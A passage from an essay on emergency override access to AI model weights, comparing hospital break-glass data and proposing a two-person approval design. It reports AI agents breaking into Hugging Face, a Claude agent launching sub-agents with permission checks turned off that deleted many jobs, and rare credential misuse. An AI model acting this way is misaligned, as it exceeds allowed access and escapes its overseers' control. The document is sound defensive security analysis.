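In two incidents, AI labs responded quickly by restricting access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and went through the other workloads one by one. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. As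 the companies and commentators describe them, neither response involved opening access to the weights.

The April incident also shows that learning about a problem can take much longer than fixing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic. Faster access to the weights would not have helped Anthropic find out sooner.

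Urgent research is the exception in the table. A researcher who doesn't yet know what is wrong cannot always say in advance which analysis to run, and may need to look at the weights directly. This is seldom too urgent to wait for a second person's approval, as long as the lab has already stopped the model.

### Lent credentials and two-person approval

In the survey by Hassidim and colleagues, the reason students gave most often for borrowing a login was that they had no account. A lab engineer could face the same pressure to borrow access at night if her approver is asleep and customers are waiting. A security key is harder to lend than a password, but an approver could leave hers in a shared computer or agree to approve whatever a colleague sends. No lab has published evidence that its staff do this, so the risk is inferred from how people in hospitals react to delays in getting access.

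If staff shared logins, requiring a second person's approval would protect the weights much less. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given account in a year. If the requester's and approver's accounts are independent, the chance of taking over both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If the requester can also use the approver's login, the attacker needs only one account, and the chance is 2%. Sharing makes the theft 50 times as likely, even though two names still appear in the log.

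Most cases lie between these extremes. Let p be the chance of taking over an account, and s the chance that control of the requester's account is enough to get the second approval too. The attacker then succeeds with probability

P = p × (s + (1 − s) × p)

With p at 2%, the result depends heavily on s:

| Chance that one account is enough (s) | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
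| 5% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 1.02% |
| 100% | 2% |

An approver who never shares her login can also raise s by approving requests without reading them. Anthropic has seen similar carelessness among users of its AI coding tool, who must approve certain commands before the tool runs them. The company judged this check weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users stop being careful. Most users also approved code changes automatically. An approver may take requests for access to model weights more seriously, but if she sees only honest requests for a year, she has just as little reason to read them closely.

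The risk also grows with the number of approvers. If ten people can approve each other's requests and their accounts are independent, the chance that an attacker takes over at least two of them is about 1.6%, 40 times the chance for a single pair. With five people it is about 0.4%. A lab that adds approvers so that one is always awake should therefore keep the on-call rota small and let only the person on duty approve requests.

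### Open sessions and AI agents

Hospital staff kept sessions open with tricks such as the styrofoam cups that Smith and colleagues described, but Anthropic's hourly login is much less of a burden than the timers clinicians complained about. It requires at most eight logins in an eight-hour day. At one minute each, they take eight minutes, compared with the 90 minutes that a physician told Koppel and colleagues he lost to logging in.

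Long tasks are more likely to cause trouble. If copying weights between two approved sites takes five hours and the engineer's permission ends after one hour, she has to start again or ask for a permission that doesn't expire. Engineers could come to rely on accounts with standing access to avoid this, so the lab should let the software finish an approved task after the engineer's permission has ended.

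AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, add another user to an open session. When an agent works under an employee's credentials, its actions appear in the log under her name, just as a student's do when he borrows a doctor's password. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used credentials in ways the user had not intended. The August report, as rud.is describes it, includes a more serious case, in which an employee gave an agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out because one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it had no monitoring record.

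Neither case involved weights, but they support giving each agent its own account so that the log shows who did what. A lab should also not count an agent as the second person, because an attacker who controls the requester's computer may also control the agents running on it.

### Routine use, empty reasons and missed reviews

Only 180 of the 33,577 overrides that Hystad counted at Sørlandet were for emergencies, and Røstad and Edsberg judged another Norwegian hospital's log too large to audit for misuse. Lab staff could also use the emergency route for ordinary work if it were quicker than the normal one, and a theft would then be one log entry among hundreds. They would have little reason to do so if the normal route were quicker, which labs can arrange more easily than hospitals because they have fewer users and fewer kinds of work to provide for.

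In February 2026 Anthropic called its whole set of stronger protections feasible. This is the company's own judgement, and it does not show how long employees typically wait for approval, which is the first thing to check to learn whether staff are tempted to work around two-person approval.

Stated reasons would probably be as vague at labs as they were in Porto, where urgency was the only reason given for 40% of the overrides that Ferreira and colleagues counted. Anthropic requires a justification for access to weights, but it has not published what counts as one. If an engineer gives an incident number, a reviewer can check it against the incident's own record, which has a time and a description. If the engineer writes only "urgent fix," the reviewer has no record to check it against, even when it is true.

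Riksrevisjonen in Norway and OAIC in Australia found that reviews lapsed in hospitals and clinics even where written procedures called for them. A lapse at Anthropic shows that a lab with a large security programme can also miss an exception for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological misuse blocked nothing in the traffic from outside firms that it paid to rate its models. This traffic included roughly 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

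This failure did not involve the weights either, but it is relevant to any override. A hospital that neglects to review its log can still do so later, but Anthropic had no log of flags to review. An emergency function should therefore never be able to change how the system records its use.

### Where labs differ from hospitals

Neither the theft of model weights nor the improper reading of a psychiatric note can be undone, but the theft can harm many more people. An improper look at one chart usually harms one patient, whereas thieves can pass a copied model to one another, and each can use it against people who have no connection with the lab. A hospital can therefore accept some improper overrides to keep access quick, as long as it finds and punishes them, but a lab cannot accept even one if the override permits a full copy.

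Punishment is also a weaker deterrent against the people a lab has to fear. Under the incentive rule from the discussion of hospital overrides, a user goes ahead when the access is worth more than the effort plus the expected penalty. If a lab reviews every use, a thief is almost certain to face the penalty, but a foreign intelligence service may pay more for the weights than any employee stands to lose, and can help the thief leave the country. Reviewing access afterward deters curious and careless users, but the lab needs controls that prevent or slow copying to protect the weights from a well-paid thief.

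Anthropic does not claim to have such controls against the most capable attackers. Its current protections do not cover states that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anyone eligible to use an emergency override on weights would almost certainly meet this definition, so the override would give extra power to people the protections do not cover. According to rud.is, Anthropic also says that no developer of the most advanced models yet meets the standard needed against such attackers.

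Two other differences make the lab's problem easier. The first is the small number of users, which makes it possible to check every override. If a lab had one override a week and spent three hours reviewing each, the reviews would take 156 hours a year. Even at 15 minutes each, reviewing all of Sørlandet's overrides from two months would have taken about 8,400 hours.

The other concerns time. A doctor may have minutes to find out what drug a patient has taken. A lab that waits 20 minutes for an approver loses money and annoys customers, and the delay may do more serious harm to customers in health care or emergency services. But those customers need a backup for any outside service, since an override can't fix every failure. Some emergencies at a lab do require action within minutes, such as a theft in progress or a model attacking other computers, but the action needed is to stop something.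 OpenAI's monitoring of models already works this way. When a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### A possible design

The following design is a proposal based on evidence from hospitals and the labs' own documents. No lab has published a test of it.

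1. The normal route should be fast. One approver should be on call at all times, with a target such as ten minutes for an answer. This removes the main reason to lend credentials or use the override for ordinary work.
2. The override should offer a few fixed actions: stop a model, restore a stored copy, or move an encrypted copy to a listed site. None of them should let a person open the weights or take a copy out. The worst result of misuse is then an outage, which the lab can repair. Deleting the last copy is not on the list because nobody could repair that.
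3. The system should notify a second person at once, and she should be able to halt the action. She doesn't have to approve it first, so the emergency can't stall because she is in the shower.
4. The permission should cover one action and end with it, or after a short fixed time.
5. Someone outside the user's team should review every use within a few days, comparing the log with the incident record. The system should write the log where the user cannot change it.
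6. The lab should hold drills several times a year, at night as well as during the day.
7. If staff use the override for the same cause three times in a quarter, the lab should change the normal rule or fix the fault that causes it.

The second person's notice is useful against theft only if copying the weights takes longer than her response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying, and then allows another 30 minutes to clear it. If a lab took an hour to react to a theft, the earlier table shows that a speed of 100 megabytes per second would be just slow enough, even for the compressed file, while 1,000 would be much too fast. The override should therefore never raise the limit for traffic leaving the secure area. Transfers between listed sites can use a separate, faster connection that leads nowhere else.

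Drills would keep staff familiar with a function they hardly ever need. Staff at the Australian clinics evidently weren't familiar with theirs. As part of the drills, the lab can occasionally send approvers false requests that they should refuse, such as one for a full copy of the weights with a made-up incident number, and count how many they approve. This gives an estimate of s in the formula above. If approvers refuse all of 60 test requests, the lab can be about 95% confident that they would approve fewer than 5% of similar ones. The test doesn't detect lent logins, which the lab has to look for separately.

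The threshold of three uses in a quarter is a judgement, and it could be two or five. Setting it beforehand matters more than the exact number, because each override will seem reasonable when someone reviews it on its own. The user in Porto described by Ferreira and colleagues, who claimed 131 times to belong to the authorised group, would have passed the threshold long before the hospital's research team counted the claims.

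Suppose a faulty update damages the model's file on the servers and the model stops answering. The engineer on duty chooses "restore" and enters the incident number, and the security engineer on call gets a message with her name and the chosen action. The software copies the stored weights to the servers, checks that the fingerprints match and starts the model. The engineer on duty never has the file, so she can't steal it or leave it on a laptop. If an attacker sent the same request from her account, the result would be an unnecessary restart.

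### The case for having no override

A lab could also require two people to approve every action on the weights, even in an emergency. The strongest reason is that none of the emergencies in the table clearly requires one person to open the file alone, so an override would add risk for almost no benefit. An override would also help impostors. A caller who says the service is down and he needs access immediately is much more convincing at a company that has an emergency procedure for that situation, and a state attacker has time to learn how staff talk about the procedure.

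Labs are moving towards systems where human access is rarer. According to its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic has built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and plans to run models in isolated environments soon. In May it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it built the prototypes partly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity. If most of the work can be done in an isolated environment, an override that opens it from outside defeats the purpose of isolating it.

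The main objection to having no emergency procedure comes from hospitals. When a rule blocked urgent work, staff rarely gave up the work and instead found ways around the rule, such as writing the lock code on the supply room door. If a lab has no emergency procedure and its approval system fails, engineers may keep a spare copy of the weights for next time or give a few trusted people standing access. Either would be worse than an override, since it would be available every day and might not appear in any log. Google's remark that complete removal of access may not be viable supports the same objection.

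Much of this disagreement disappears when the lab treats copying and repair separately. The case against an override is convincing for any action that would let a person read the weights or take them out, because no plausible emergency requires it and nobody could reverse the damage. Stopping, restoring and moving the weights through sealed software carry much less risk, and staff who lack a quick way to do these things have the strongest reason to invent a workaround.

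A failed approval system is the hardest case for a lab that wants no override at all. The lab could give two sealed security keys to different people in different places. Together the keys could restart the approval system, but they couldn't open the weights. This keeps the two-person rule in force when the software that enforces it is down, provided that neither person holds both keys. Finding both people at night might take an hour or two. Drills would show how long it takes, and whether anyone needed something in the meantime that the sealed software could not do.
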